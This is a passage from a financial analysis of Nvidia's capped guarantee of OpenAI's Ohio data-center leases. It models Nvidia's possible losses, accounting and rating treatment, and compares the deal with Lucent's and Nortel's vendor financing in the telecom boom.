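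State of AI exaggerates, however, in writing that repayment falls due only when Nvidia cannot collect it. OpenAI could miss payments during a temporary cash shortage and recover later. It could also stop paying for Ohio while still able to pay, because it had found cheaper computing elsewhere. Without its promise to reimburse Nvidia, OpenAI might be able to abandon an expensive lease and leave Nvidia with much of the bill. The promise removes most of the incentive to do so, which is probably its main value. It gives Nvidia little protection if OpenAI collapses, which is the risk that worried the critics.

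### How the guarantee can end

The 8-K lists four ways Nvidia's obligation can end: 20 years pass from the start of the lease, OpenAI ends the lease under its terms, OpenAI gains a satisfactory credit rating, or another "customary" termination event occurs. In the form attached to the 10-Q, these other events include full payment of the shortfall, a strong enough credit rating for a replacement tenant or its guarantor, and OpenAI replacing Nvidia's promise with one from a bank or insurer. Three more events are redacted.

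The rating clause would help both companies if OpenAI became financially strong, because Nvidia would lose a large contingent liability and OpenAI would no longer need its supplier's support. The clause is less favorable to the lenders. Once the rating is high enough, Nvidia is automatically released from all further obligations, so a rating agency's judgment at one point in the 20-year lease would apparently leave the lenders with no claim on Nvidia if OpenAI ran into trouble several years later.

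If OpenAI ended a lease itself, Nvidia's guarantee would end too. The lease is not public, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI may leave or what it would have to pay. Lenders would presumably insist on a large termination fee or very limited rights to leave, because they would otherwise lose the tenant and the guarantor together.

### Exclusivity and the stake in SB Energy

Nvidia says in its 10-Q that it receives the exclusive right to supply the site's AI computing in exchange for the guarantees. This right lasts at least 20 years from the start of each lease, with limited exceptions that Nvidia has not explained. A fee is still possible, because the form refers to a separate letter agreement with a party whose name Nvidia redacted.

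The exclusivity period may outlast the guarantee. If OpenAI gained a strong credit rating in 2031, Nvidia would stop guaranteeing its leases, but the published clause sets a minimum of 20 years for exclusivity. Whether exclusivity would continue after the guarantee ends depends partly on redacted terms. If it does, OpenAI could be tied to Nvidia for most of two decades in return for a few years of support.

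According to Nvidia's announcement, the exclusivity covers the whole campus, but The Next Web, drawing on the Journal, reports that it covers only the first half. The clause in the form covers only the premises under each guaranteed lease, which fits the narrower account. A separate agreement might extend it to the rest of the campus, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to want that before using its option.

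Nvidia's $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy may be half what it has promised. Two days before the signing, The Information reported that Nvidia was considering investing up to $3 billion, half at signing and half when SB Energy went public. The draft prospectus supports the larger figure. According to 李, Nvidia has committed $3 billion through two private deals linked to the share sale, one of which lets it buy at a 10% discount to the public price. Renaissance Capital identifies the deals as a private placement and a prepaid forward contract, in which the buyer pays now for shares it will receive later. If the discount applies to half the $3 billion, Nvidia would get about $1.67 billion of shares for $1.5 billion.

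OpenAI has a larger potential gain from its landlord, SB Energy, which gave it warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in return for becoming a tenant. 李 reports that the warrants' estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June. OpenAI will receive them in stages if SB Energy's market value reaches certain targets after the share sale. OpenAI therefore profits if investors value SB Energy highly, and that value depends heavily on OpenAI's leases and Nvidia's guarantee of them.

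Investors have not yet had a chance to set that value. SB Energy had hoped to sell shares as early as September, but by October it was considering waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

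## How much Nvidia could lose

Under the August contract, Nvidia could owe at most $105 billion, slightly less than its revenue in a single quarter. Nobody outside the deal can calculate the likely loss, because Nvidia has withheld the schedule of guaranteed minimum values. Its accounts show how large a loss it could bear, and a simple model shows how much the loss would depend on the state of the AI industry when OpenAI stopped paying.

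### The cap against Nvidia's finances

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The cash, debt and free cash flow figures below are for the previous quarter and come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and its 10-Q. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left from its operations after paying for equipment and other long-term assets.

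| Measure | Amount | $105 billion cap (August) as a multiple | $250 billion (July report) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, October quarter | $115.8 billion | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Operating income, October quarter | $77.5 billion | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Net income, October quarter | $65.3 billion | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Cash and marketable debt securities, 26 July | $56.6 billion | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Debt, 26 July | $33.4 billion | 3.1 | 7.5 |
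| Free cash flow, six months to 26 July | $69.9 billion | 1.5 | 3.6 |

At October's rate, Nvidia earns $105 billion in a little under five months. It would need almost a year to earn $250 billion.

Nvidia's cash and debt securities in July would have covered only about half the cap. Net income in the July quarter was $59.7 billion, but free cash flow was only $21.3 billion, partly because Nvidia had given some investment-grade customers longer to pay and was building up inventory before launching Vera Rubin. By October customers owed it $81 billion, up from $63.1 billion in July, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). Nvidia also held $42.8 billion of listed shares in July, but these would probably lose value in an AI slump.

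Nvidia could keep far more cash. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, and its board has authorized another $227.3 billion in share buybacks. According to Insider, it plans to use that authorization through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, before any of the Ohio guarantees take effect. Nvidia therefore plans to spend more than twice the guarantee's cap on buybacks before it can owe much in Ohio. This suggests that its management does not see the guarantee as a strain, but the money spent on buybacks will not be available to cover it.

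Suppliers have a much larger claim on Nvidia's cash. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory chips, and to $390 billion in October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its commitments to suppliers and customers together reached $540 billion. Of the $279 billion committed as of July, $267 billion was due by the end of fiscal 2029, around the time the first Ohio buildings open. If Nvidia stopped placing large orders, it would have paid most of that amount before the guarantee reached its full size. But it will more likely keep ordering and have both obligations at once.

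### Neither a debt nor a forecast

Nvidia must repay its $33.4 billion of debt whatever happens to OpenAI. Under the Ohio guarantees, it will owe money only if OpenAI defaults, and then mainly the amount the landlord cannot recover. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees. None of the Ohio buildings has opened, so the lack of payments doesn't show that the guarantees there are safe.

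The cap is a poor forecast of Nvidia's loss because its exposure will change every year. If the nine phases are equal in size, each adds about $11.7 billion when it opens. If OpenAI failed with three phases open, Nvidia would lose at most about $35 billion, excluding any payment for unfinished buildings. Once all nine are open, the maximum loss should fall as OpenAI pays its rent. If it fell by the same amount each year for 20 years, it would be about $52 billion after ten.

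Nvidia would be most exposed around 2030 and for a few years afterwards, when all the guaranteed buildings should be open and OpenAI will have paid little of its rent. The July proposal would have exposed Nvidia sooner, because it also covered SB Energy's construction debt.

### From $860 million to $118 billion

The maximum Nvidia could owe on all its guarantees grew about 137-fold in a year. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) puts the latest total at $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than Nvidia disclosed in August.

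| End of quarter | Maximum under all guarantees | Maximum without Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $0.86 billion | $0.86 billion |
| April 2026 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| July 2026, with the August contract added | $108.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $118 billion | about $13 billion |

The Ohio cap did not change between August and October, so the increase came from other deals. Guarantees outside Ohio nearly quadrupled in three months. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for a data center linked to Anthropic and run by Nscale, a British neocloud. A deal like that could explain much of the increase. Nvidia still has to pay only if a partner defaults. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing.

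The earlier guarantees gave Nvidia better protection. Partners had put $712 million in escrow, about 20% of the $3.5 billion maximum. The same share of the Ohio cap would be $21 billion, but Nvidia describes the Ohio guarantees in its 10-Q without mentioning escrow. Nvidia had also received warrants in exchange for the earlier guarantees, according to State of AI, so it stood to gain if those partners' shares rose. In Ohio it received exclusivity, which has value only if a tenant at the site keeps buying chips.

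Guarantees are only one of the ways Nvidia supports its customers. In September 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, disclosed that Nvidia would buy any of its computing capacity that other customers did not take, through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia has since made similar promises to other companies, and by July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to what it calls AI cloud agreements. A cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia whenever it finds a customer willing to pay more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, so Nvidia pays most when demand is weak.

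Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data-center leases that have not started and that it expects to pass on to other companies. Together, these leases, the AI cloud agreements and the guarantees came to about $165 billion of support as of August. The Ohio guarantee made up a little under two-thirds of that total.

In August, Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore judged Nvidia's direct credit exposure to be small. He could reasonably have left out the cloud agreements and leases, because they expose Nvidia to weak demand and not directly to a borrower's default. But weak demand and defaults are likely to happen together, so an estimate of credit exposure alone understates Nvidia's risk.

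### The expected loss

A rough estimate of what the Ohio guarantee will cost needs three inputs:

expected loss = chance of default × (guaranteed value − recovery)

Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI has a 20% chance of defaulting and that all $105 billion would be guaranteed at that time. If OpenAI defaults and the landlord recovers 80% of the guaranteed value from a new tenant or a sale, Nvidia pays the remaining $21 billion. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of default gives an expected loss of $4.2 billion. If the landlord recovers only 40%, Nvidia pays $63 billion and the expected loss is $12.6 billion.

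These are small sums for Nvidia, which at its October rate earns $4.2 billion in about six days and $12.6 billion in less than three weeks. But an expected loss is an average over possible outcomes. In the $4.2 billion example, Nvidia has a four-in-five chance of paying nothing and a one-in-five chance of paying $21 billion. An insurer with thousands of unrelated contracts can plan around the average because good and bad outcomes offset each other. Nvidia has one very large contract, so it also needs to know whether it could afford to pay the $21 billion.

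Both expected losses are equally sensitive to the chance of default, and would halve if it were 10%. A chance well above 10% is easy to defend, because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating and the guarantees last 20 years. The example also overstates the cost of a late default, because the guaranteed value should have fallen by then.

### Wrong-way risk

The calculation so far treats the chance of default and the recovery as independent, but they probably aren't. OpenAI is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when the landlord would struggle to find another tenant. This is called wrong-way risk, meaning that exposure is largest when the counterparty is most likely to default.

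Suppose, in another invented example, that there is an 80% chance that demand for computing is strong and a 20% chance that it is weak. If demand is weak, OpenAI is much more likely to default, and the landlord recovers much less when it does.

| Demand for computing | Chance | Chance that OpenAI defaults | Recovery | Nvidia pays after a default | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
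| Strong | 80% | 10% | 80% | $21 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Weak | 20% | 60% | 40% | $63 billion | $7.6 billion |

The overall chance of default is still 20% (80% × 10% + 20% × 60%). The expected loss is about $9.2 billion, more than four-fifths of it from the weak market, even though a weak market is unlikely.

Most defaults happen in the weak market, so the average recovery when OpenAI defaults is 56%, compared with 72% across both markets. Ignoring this link and using the 72% figure with a 20% chance of default gives an expected loss of only $5.9 billion. The correct figure is more than 50% higher.

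Huang claims that Nvidia could rent the site to someone else. State of AI responds that the site may well be easy to re-let in general, but that Nvidia's loss under the guarantee depends on whether it would be easy to re-let after OpenAI became insolvent. The article adds that nobody can price this risk, because no purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts has ever needed a new tenant. There is indeed no comparable transaction, so any recovery rate, including the ones above, is a guess. Nvidia must still have put some price on the risk before it signed.

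### If OpenAI fails alone

OpenAI could also fail while the rest of the industry does well. It might lose its customers to Anthropic or Google, or run out of money because it committed to more computing than it could sell. Demand for computing would still be strong, and the companies that took its customers would need more. Other companies were interested in the site's power, at least in the summer of 2026. In this case Huang's argument works fairly well, and an 80% recovery is plausible.

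OpenAI's failure would also free a lot of computing capacity elsewhere. Its existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts, compared with 4.25 gigawatts for the guaranteed part of the Ohio site. Other landlords and cloud companies would be trying to replace OpenAI at the same time, and Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI, might have to offer large discounts. The Ohio site's own power supply would help it compete with sites that have less reliable electricity, but tenants would still have plenty of choice.

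A new tenant would also have to pay a high rent to prevent a large shortfall. OpenAI owes around $200 billion over 20 years for the guaranteed phases, by a rough estimate, or about $10 billion a year. At an illustrative discount rate of 8%, those payments would be worth about $98 billion today. If the contract values a new lease in this way and the guaranteed values add up to $105 billion, a tenant would have to pay about 86% of OpenAI's rent to recover 80% of that total. A tenant that filled every building but paid half as much as OpenAI would leave a shortfall of about $56 billion, so Nvidia could still owe a great deal.

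The power and transmission part of the guaranteed value depends less on AI. If the data center were empty, households and factories could use its electricity, provided the lines could carry it, which might reduce the loss. But the project has to pay for its power plants and lines whether or not it uses them, so a long search for a tenant would be expensive.

Nvidia could also lose sales, depending on which company replaced OpenAI. If Google took over the site and Nvidia let it use Google chips, the guarantee might cost Nvidia almost nothing, but Nvidia would lose the hardware sales that were its reason for giving the guarantee. If Nvidia insisted on its exclusivity instead, it would put off some tenants and might have to pay a larger shortfall.

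### A bad year for Nvidia

The worst time for Nvidia if OpenAI failed would be in a slump around 2030, soon after the last guaranteed building opened. With a 40% recovery, Nvidia would owe $63 billion. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI might also become worthless. That loss would reduce Nvidia's reported profit but use no cash, because it has already paid for the shares.

Nvidia could lose as much from lower sales as from the guarantee. Kress estimates that the major AI labs will provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. At the October quarter's rate, that is about $65 billion a year in revenue and roughly $48 billion in gross profit. If the labs stopped buying for 16 months, Nvidia would lose about as much gross profit as it would owe under the guarantee in this example. The labs' share is also rising, and in a general slump other customers would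 buy less too.

Nvidia could probably still pay. If its operating income fell 50% from October's level, it would earn $63 billion before tax in about five months. If operating income fell 80%, that would take about a year. Nvidia could also use its right to wait up to a year before choosing a remedy, and it could stop buying back shares.

Supply commitments would be a greater danger than the guarantee in such a slump. As of October, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, more than three times the Ohio cap. If it has similar commitments in 2030, it might have to pay for memory chips it could not use while also covering the Ohio shortfall and earning much less. The guarantee alone is unlikely to bankrupt Nvidia, but it would take a lot of cash when the company already had too many other bills.

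Under the July proposal, a 40% recovery on $250 billion would have cost Nvidia $150 billion. That is about six months of operating income at October's record rate, or nearly two and a half years of it if operating income had fallen by 80%. The smaller cap therefore substantially reduces Nvidia's potential loss, provided Nvidia does not use its option to guarantee the rest of the site.

### How Nvidia accounts for the guarantee

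Nvidia disclosed the Ohio guarantees under Item 2.03 of Form 8-K, which covers both direct debts and obligations under off-balance-sheet arrangements. Off-balance-sheet arrangements include many guarantees of another company's obligations.

Item 2.03 requires a company to disclose the most it might have to pay and any right it has to recover the money from someone else. The 8-K therefore gives the $105 billion cap and OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia. Item 2.03 does not require an estimate of the likely loss, and Nvidia did not give one.

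An "off balance sheet" guarantee can still appear in the accounts. Under US rules, a company that gives a guarantee generally records a liability at the start equal to the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an independent company would charge to make the same promise. The guarantor records this even if it never expects to pay, because it has given up something of value by promising to cover a loss. For the Ohio guarantees, the fair value should be far below $105 billion. With the invented inputs above, it might be close to the $9.2 billion expected loss. An independent guarantor would charge more than that for taking the risk, but less because any payment would be years away.

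The later accounting depends on the type of guarantee. For an ordinary guarantee, a company usually reduces the liability as the risk passes and records a separate reserve for expected credit losses. If the guarantee counts as a derivative, as Nvidia's earlier lease guarantees did, every change in its estimated fair value affects the company's profit for that quarter.

In Nvidia's July-quarter 10-Q, the paragraph about the earlier guarantees refers readers to the note on derivatives, but the paragraph about Ohio does not. Nvidia may plan to account for the Ohio guarantee differently. It may also have left out the reference because it signed the Ohio contract three weeks after the quarter ended on 26 July and had nothing to record for it in that quarter.

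The accounting choice could greatly affect reported profits. Suppose Nvidia treated the Ohio guarantee as a derivative and raised its estimate of OpenAI's chance of default from 20% to 40%. Assuming a 40% recovery, the expected loss would rise from $12.6 billion to $25.2 billion. Nvidia would report a loss of roughly $12.6 billion, about a fifth of its October-quarter net income, before paying anything under the guarantee. Investors would learn about the problem early, but reported profits could swing widely with Nvidia's own estimate of a private company's chance of default.

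State of AI doubts that Nvidia could keep describing the value of its guarantees as immaterial after signing one for $105 billion. That doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because materiality depends on the guarantee's fair value, not its cap. Auditors often start by asking whether an amount exceeds 5% of a company's yearly profit before tax. Nvidia's operating income is running at about $310 billion a year, so 5% would be around $15 billion, more than every expected loss above except the one that assumes a 40% chance of default. But the rules also require companies to consider why an amount matters, and investors plainly care about this one.

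The guarantee could also slightly reduce the revenue Nvidia reports. Accounting rules can require a company that gives a guarantee as part of a sale to treat part of the sale price as payment for the guarantee. Nvidia gave this guarantee in exchange for the exclusive right to supply the site, so it may have to subtract some of the guarantee's value from its revenue there.

### How rating agencies might count it

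Rating agencies do not have to follow a company's accounts when they measure its debt. They often add debt-like obligations to reported borrowing, and they can count all, some or none of a guarantee depending on how likely they think a payment is. They can also consider an obligation before it begins. In February, Moody's drew attention to about $662 billion of data-center leases that the largest cloud companies had signed but that had not yet started, according to Fortune (2026). Those leases were still off the companies' balance sheets. An agency that took the same view of Nvidia could consider the Ohio guarantees years before the first building opens.

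No major agency seems to have published an assessment of the Ohio guarantee. In November, three months after Nvidia disclosed the deal, S&P warned that it would probably cut Nvidia's rating, citing governance. That suggests S&P did not see the guarantee as an urgent threat, although it may have been waiting until the buildings were closer to opening.

Nvidia's debt would be modest relative to its current profits even if an agency counted the whole cap as debt. Adding the $105 billion cap to July's $33.4 billion of debt gives about $138 billion, less than half of the $310 billion a year that Nvidia is making in operating income. But if operating income fell by 80%, the same $138 billion would be more than twice a year's operating income. An agency should give this second comparison more weight than it would for a guarantee of an unrelated company, because OpenAI would also be most likely to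 default during a slump that severe.

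## Whether supplier finance inflates demand for AI chips

The Ohio guarantee cannot explain why Nvidia's sales in the October 2026 quarter were about double those of a year earlier. Nvidia records revenue when it ships hardware and judges that it will probably be paid, and the Ohio site will not be ready for the hardware until about 2028. Some chips may ship a few months before a building opens, but they are very unlikely to ship two years before. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia expects from Vera Rubin, the site's first 800 megawatts would bring in about $32 billion, or 7% of Nvidia's current annual sales.

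Nvidia's other support for its customers began earlier and could already have raised its sales. Tully (Fortune, November 2025) wrote that Nvidia was "shaping demand for its own chips" by helping to fund buyers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave. The size of any increase depends on whether, and when, anyone would have bought the same chips without Nvidia's help.

### Extra sales, early sales and changes of buyer

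Suppose Nvidia supports a customer that then buys $10 billion of chips in 2028. If chips are scarce, other companies might have bought $4 billion of them that year, so the support only changed who bought them. The customer might have bought another $3 billion in 2029 anyway, so the support only moved those sales forward. Nvidia would not have sold the remaining $3 billion without the support. In this invented example, the support raises Nvidia's sales by $6 billion in 2028 and lowers them by $3 billion in 2029, a net gain of $3 billion over the two years.

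Sales brought forward mislead investors the most, because they make growth look faster at first and the next year look worse. Extra sales may be sound. If the customer lacked only a credit rating, and people will pay enough for the computing to cover the cost of the chips, Nvidia's support has solved a lending problem. If people won't pay that much, the support has inflated demand in the way critics worry about.

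When Nvidia cannot make enough chips, helping one customer buy them mostly takes chips from another. Its support adds more to total sales when chips are plentiful but money or powered buildings are scarce. The period for which Nvidia forecasts a chip shortage ends shortly before the Ohio site opens, so the Ohio guarantee is more likely than Nvidia's 2025 and 2026 customer support to produce extra sales.

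### The other companies interested in Ohio

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all reportedly discussed the Ohio site with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This is fairly good evidence that so much power in one place would have attracted a tenant even if Nvidia had refused to help OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about chip sales. Discussing a site falls short of offering to lease it, and nobody has reported how much of the site these companies wanted or what they would have paid.

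The effect on Nvidia would also have depended on which company moved in. Microsoft has excellent credit and buys a lot of Nvidia hardware, so Nvidia might have made similar sales to it without a guarantee. Google might have filled the buildings with its own chips, in which case OpenAI's purchases are extra sales for Nvidia but total demand for AI chips is about the same. Anthropic uses several companies' chips and might also have needed a guarantor, since Nvidia was reportedly considering credit support for another data center linked to Anthropic.

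If OpenAI had lost this site, it might have found others later or found less power, so some of its Ohio purchases are probably ones it would otherwise have made later.

### What Lucent and Nortel lent

The usual cautionary example of supplier finance is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Startups raised billions of dollars to build networks and compete with established phone companies. They needed equipment years before they would have many customers, and manufacturers competed to lend them the money to buy it.

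Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was one of the largest lenders. In its annual report, Lucent Technologies (2002) said it had provided financing "as a condition of obtaining or bidding on" projects. Treasury & Risk (2002) describes a sales team so intent on revenue that warnings about customers' credit "went unheeded". Lucent agreed to lend one customer, PathNet, more than the full price of the equipment, according to a CNN article quoted in Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*.

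| Year to September | Lucent's revenue | Customer financing committed | Customer financing drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $28.9 billion | $8.1 billion | about $2.1 billion |
| 2001 | $21.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2002 | $12.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

Lucent's commitments to finance customers in 2000 equaled 28% of its yearly sales, but customers had used only about a quarter of the money, which made the risk easy to miss. Redfield (2001) reviewed these commitments in *Lucent Technologies Research Report* on 2 January 2001, wrote that "things look okay here" and rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk. Over the following months Lucent canceled or restructured many of its commitments, yet the amount drawn rose by almost half. By September 2001 Lucent expected to lose $2.1 billion of the $3.0 billion outstanding.

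Lucent took charges of about $2.6 billion on customer financing over fiscal 2001 and 2002. It lost $26 billion from continuing operations in those two years, so bad loans explain only about a tenth of that loss. Its sales fell by 57%, which Lucent blamed mainly on spending cuts by large phone companies and, "although to a lesser degree", on customers' poor credit. In fiscal 2001, Lucent wrote off $2.4 billion of inventory, more than it lost that year on customer financing.

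Nortel, Lucent's Canadian competitor, had a similar experience. According to Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001, its customer financing came to $5.2 billion at the end of 2000, of which customers had drawn $1.1 billion. The $5.2 billion was about 19% of a year's sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2000, when revenue was $6.73 billion, according to Computerworld's *Nortel loss widens to $3.5 billion on falling sales*. By the end of 2002, Nortel had set aside $824 million against $1.12 billion of loans, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2003, so it expected to lose nearly three-quarters of the money.

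Nortel and Lucent had planned to pass many of these loans on to banks and investors. Nortel did so regularly until 2001, when lenders lost interest in telecom and Nortel's own credit rating fell. Lucent had set up a trust to buy its customer loans, but could not sell more loans to the trust after a credit downgrade in February 2001. The five borrowers whose loans the trust still held in 2002 had all defaulted. A Lucent insurance subsidiary had taken on the credit risk and reinsured much of it. Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI hardware could run into the same difficulty, because outside money is hardest to find when a supplier most wants to reduce its risk.

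The equipment was often worth little as collateral. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, which went bankrupt in October 2000. By December the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. The Ohio site's land and power connections should hold their value better than used telephone equipment, but bids for them could also be low if other companies in the industry were short of money, as they were when NETtel failed.

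### Winstar

Winstar, a startup building a broadband network, is the best-documented case because its bankruptcy led to a 21-day trial. The appeals-court opinion *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009) summarizes the trial court's findings.

In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a credit line of $2 billion to build its network. In return Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges. In May 2000 Winstar raised money from banks and other investors and repaid the $1.2 billion it owed. The deal might have ended there as a success, but Lucent opened a second credit line to keep the customer.

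The trial court found that Lucent then "used Winstar to inflate Lucent's own revenues". Lucent pressed Winstar to buy goods well before it needed them, which brought sales forward, and often to buy goods it never needed, which added sales that would not otherwise have happened. Winstar paid for some equipment that stayed in Lucent's own facilities. When Winstar resisted, Lucent threatened to stop lending.

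Winstar bought $125 million of software from Lucent at the end of Lucent's 2000 fiscal year, and the SEC later alleged that Lucent had improperly recorded the revenue. Lucent settled the case, in which the SEC charged it with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud.

Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April 2001 and sued Lucent for $10 billion the same day, according to CNN Money's *Winstar files bankruptcy* (2001). It blamed Lucent for missing a $90 million payment. Lucent claimed that Winstar owed it nearly $1 billion. The trial court ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had paid it in December 2000, because Lucent by then had enough influence over Winstar to count legally as an insider.

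OpenAI's Ohio deal, like Winstar's with Lucent, restricts whose equipment the customer can use. Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the site is stricter than Lucent's 70% quota, but the published terms don't set how many chips OpenAI must buy or when. Nvidia also has less power over its customer, because Lucent could refuse Winstar's next request for cash, whereas Nvidia cannot simply withdraw a guarantee once it has taken effect. Its best leverage is probably its option to support the rest of the campus, which it could decline to use if OpenAI bought too little.

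### How Nvidia compares with Lucent

Tunguz, an investor, compared the two companies in 2025 and found the similarities "striking" but wrote that "the differences matter". By August 2026 Nvidia had promised about $165 billion of support through guarantees, cloud agreements and leases, which made the similarities stronger.

| Measure | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main form of support | Loans, with some guarantees | Guarantees, share purchases and promises to rent unused capacity |
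| Commitments as a share of yearly sales | 28% | About 43%, at the July quarter's rate and excluding share purchases |
| Cash flow | $703 million used in operations over the year | $69.9 billion of free cash flow in six months |
| Average time to collect payment | 114 days | About 64 days in October |
| Largest customers | Verizon 13% and AT&T 10% of sales | Three direct customers, 54% of sales in the April quarter |

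Nvidia has promised more relative to its sales than Lucent had. The cap on the Ohio guarantee alone is 27% of Nvidia's yearly sales at the July rate, and all of Lucent's commitments together were almost the same share of Lucent's sales. The figures are not quite equivalent, because the Ohio guarantee starts years from now and its cap is far above the likely loss. But Lucent's customers had not drawn most of its commitments either.

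The difference in cash is much more reassuring. In fiscal 2000, Lucent reported a $1.4 billion profit from continuing operations, but its operations used up cash, partly because customers paid slowly and inventory grew. It was already borrowing to cover the gap. Nvidia can meet its commitments with the cash its business generates, at least while the boom lasts.

Nvidia's customers also seem to be using the chips they buy. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, cloud companies were sold out and all installed Nvidia chips were fully in use, including the older Ampere generation. Lucent, by contrast, listed excess network capacity among the reasons its market collapsed. The claim about chips comes from Nvidia itself, but in a July note Morningstar also described AI hosting companies as short of computing capacity. Jim Chanos has complained that chips are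 sitting in warehouses, which suggests not all are in use, though some delay is normal when buildings are waiting for power.

An AI lab can keep every chip busy without the computing paying for itself, because investors' money can cover the cost. But heavy use makes it unlikely that many of Nvidia's recent sales were like those the Winstar court described, in which the customer had no use for the goods.

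Nvidia's sales appear more concentrated than Lucent's, though the figure in the table comes from a weak source, The Primer Desk. The figure also exaggerates the difference, because some of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build its chips into servers for many other companies, while Verizon and AT&T used Lucent's equipment themselves.

Lucent's losses suggest that the biggest risk to Nvidia is a drop in spending by customers that don't need its financing. Lucent's sales would have collapsed when the big phone companies stopped spending, even if every borrower had repaid its loans. A sharp cut in spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would hurt Nvidia in the same way, and guaranteeing OpenAI's lease does not prevent such a cut.

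### Nvidia's memo of November 2025

Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a memo to Wall Street analysts in November 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025) describes the memo as a point-by-point answer to Michael Burry and other critics. Nvidia wrote that, unlike Lucent, it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). Chanos told Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* that Nvidia was "putting money into money-losing companies" so that they would order its chips.

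Much of this disagreement was about definitions. Nvidia described vendor financing as letting customers pay for products over several years. Neither the Ohio guarantee nor Nvidia's investment in OpenAI fits that description, so Nvidia's denial would still be accurate by its own definition. Under a broader definition that includes investing in customers and guaranteeing their debts, the denial was debatable in 2025 and is very hard to defend now, because Nvidia agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases in exchange for the right to sell it hardware.

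Several of the facts that Nvidia used to support its case have also changed:

- **Guarantees.** Nvidia wrote that it had only one, capped at $860 million. By October 2026 the maximum under all its guarantees was $118 billion.
- **Payment times.** Nvidia wrote that customers took 53 days on average to pay. Dividing what customers owed by quarterly revenue, and multiplying by the 91 days in a quarter, gives about 45 days in April 2026, using the balance sheet from NVIDIA, then 60 in July and 64 in October. This is still far below Lucent's 114 days, and Nvidia says the customers to which it gave more time are investment grade. But the trend is no longer in its favor.
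- **Investments.** Nvidia described its strategic investments as a small fraction of revenue, according to The American Bazaar. By August 2026 it had put nearly $50 billion into AI labs, about half of what it earned in revenue in the July quarter.

Nvidia also argued that AI startups raise most of their money from outside investors. This is true of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round if "outside" means anyone other than Nvidia, which provided about a quarter of the money. But Amazon, which rents computing to OpenAI, provided another $50 billion, so the two suppliers together provided about two-thirds.

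Even Zitron, one of Nvidia's harshest critics, wrote soon after the memo that Nvidia was "quite different from Lucent", mainly because it had plenty of money and, to his knowledge, was not backstopping CoreWeave's business or lending to it. Nvidia still has plenty of money. But it has since become a guarantor on a scale that neither Zitron nor the memo considered, though its largest guarantee is for OpenAI rather than CoreWeave.

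### Who was buying in 2026

Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of Nvidia's data-center products in the July quarter, or 55% of the total, according to S&P Global (2026). Other customers, including neoclouds, AI labs, governments and ordinary businesses, bought $40.3 billion. Hyperscalers' purchases grew 102% in a year, and other customers' purchases grew 138%. Each group contributed about half of the growth in dollars.

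These figures are the strongest evidence that Nvidia's 2026 sales did not depend mainly on its financial support for buyers. The biggest cloud companies pay for chips from profits and their own borrowing, and their purchases doubled without Nvidia's credit. But some of those chips serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing from these companies. If the two labs ran short of money, the cloud companies would probably order fewer chips.

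Colette Kress presented the other half of the business as a strength. Estrada (2026), writing in Fortune, agreed that Nvidia did not depend solely on a few large companies' budgets. That is true, but its other customers include the neoclouds and labs most likely to need Nvidia's financial help. A broader customer base can therefore reduce Nvidia's dependence on Microsoft while leaving more of its sales reliant on support from its own balance sheet.

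Nvidia responds that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" (Fortune, 2026). Banks do still decide whether to lend, but when Nvidia has promised to pay for a minimum share of a neocloud's capacity, that promise is part of what they assess.

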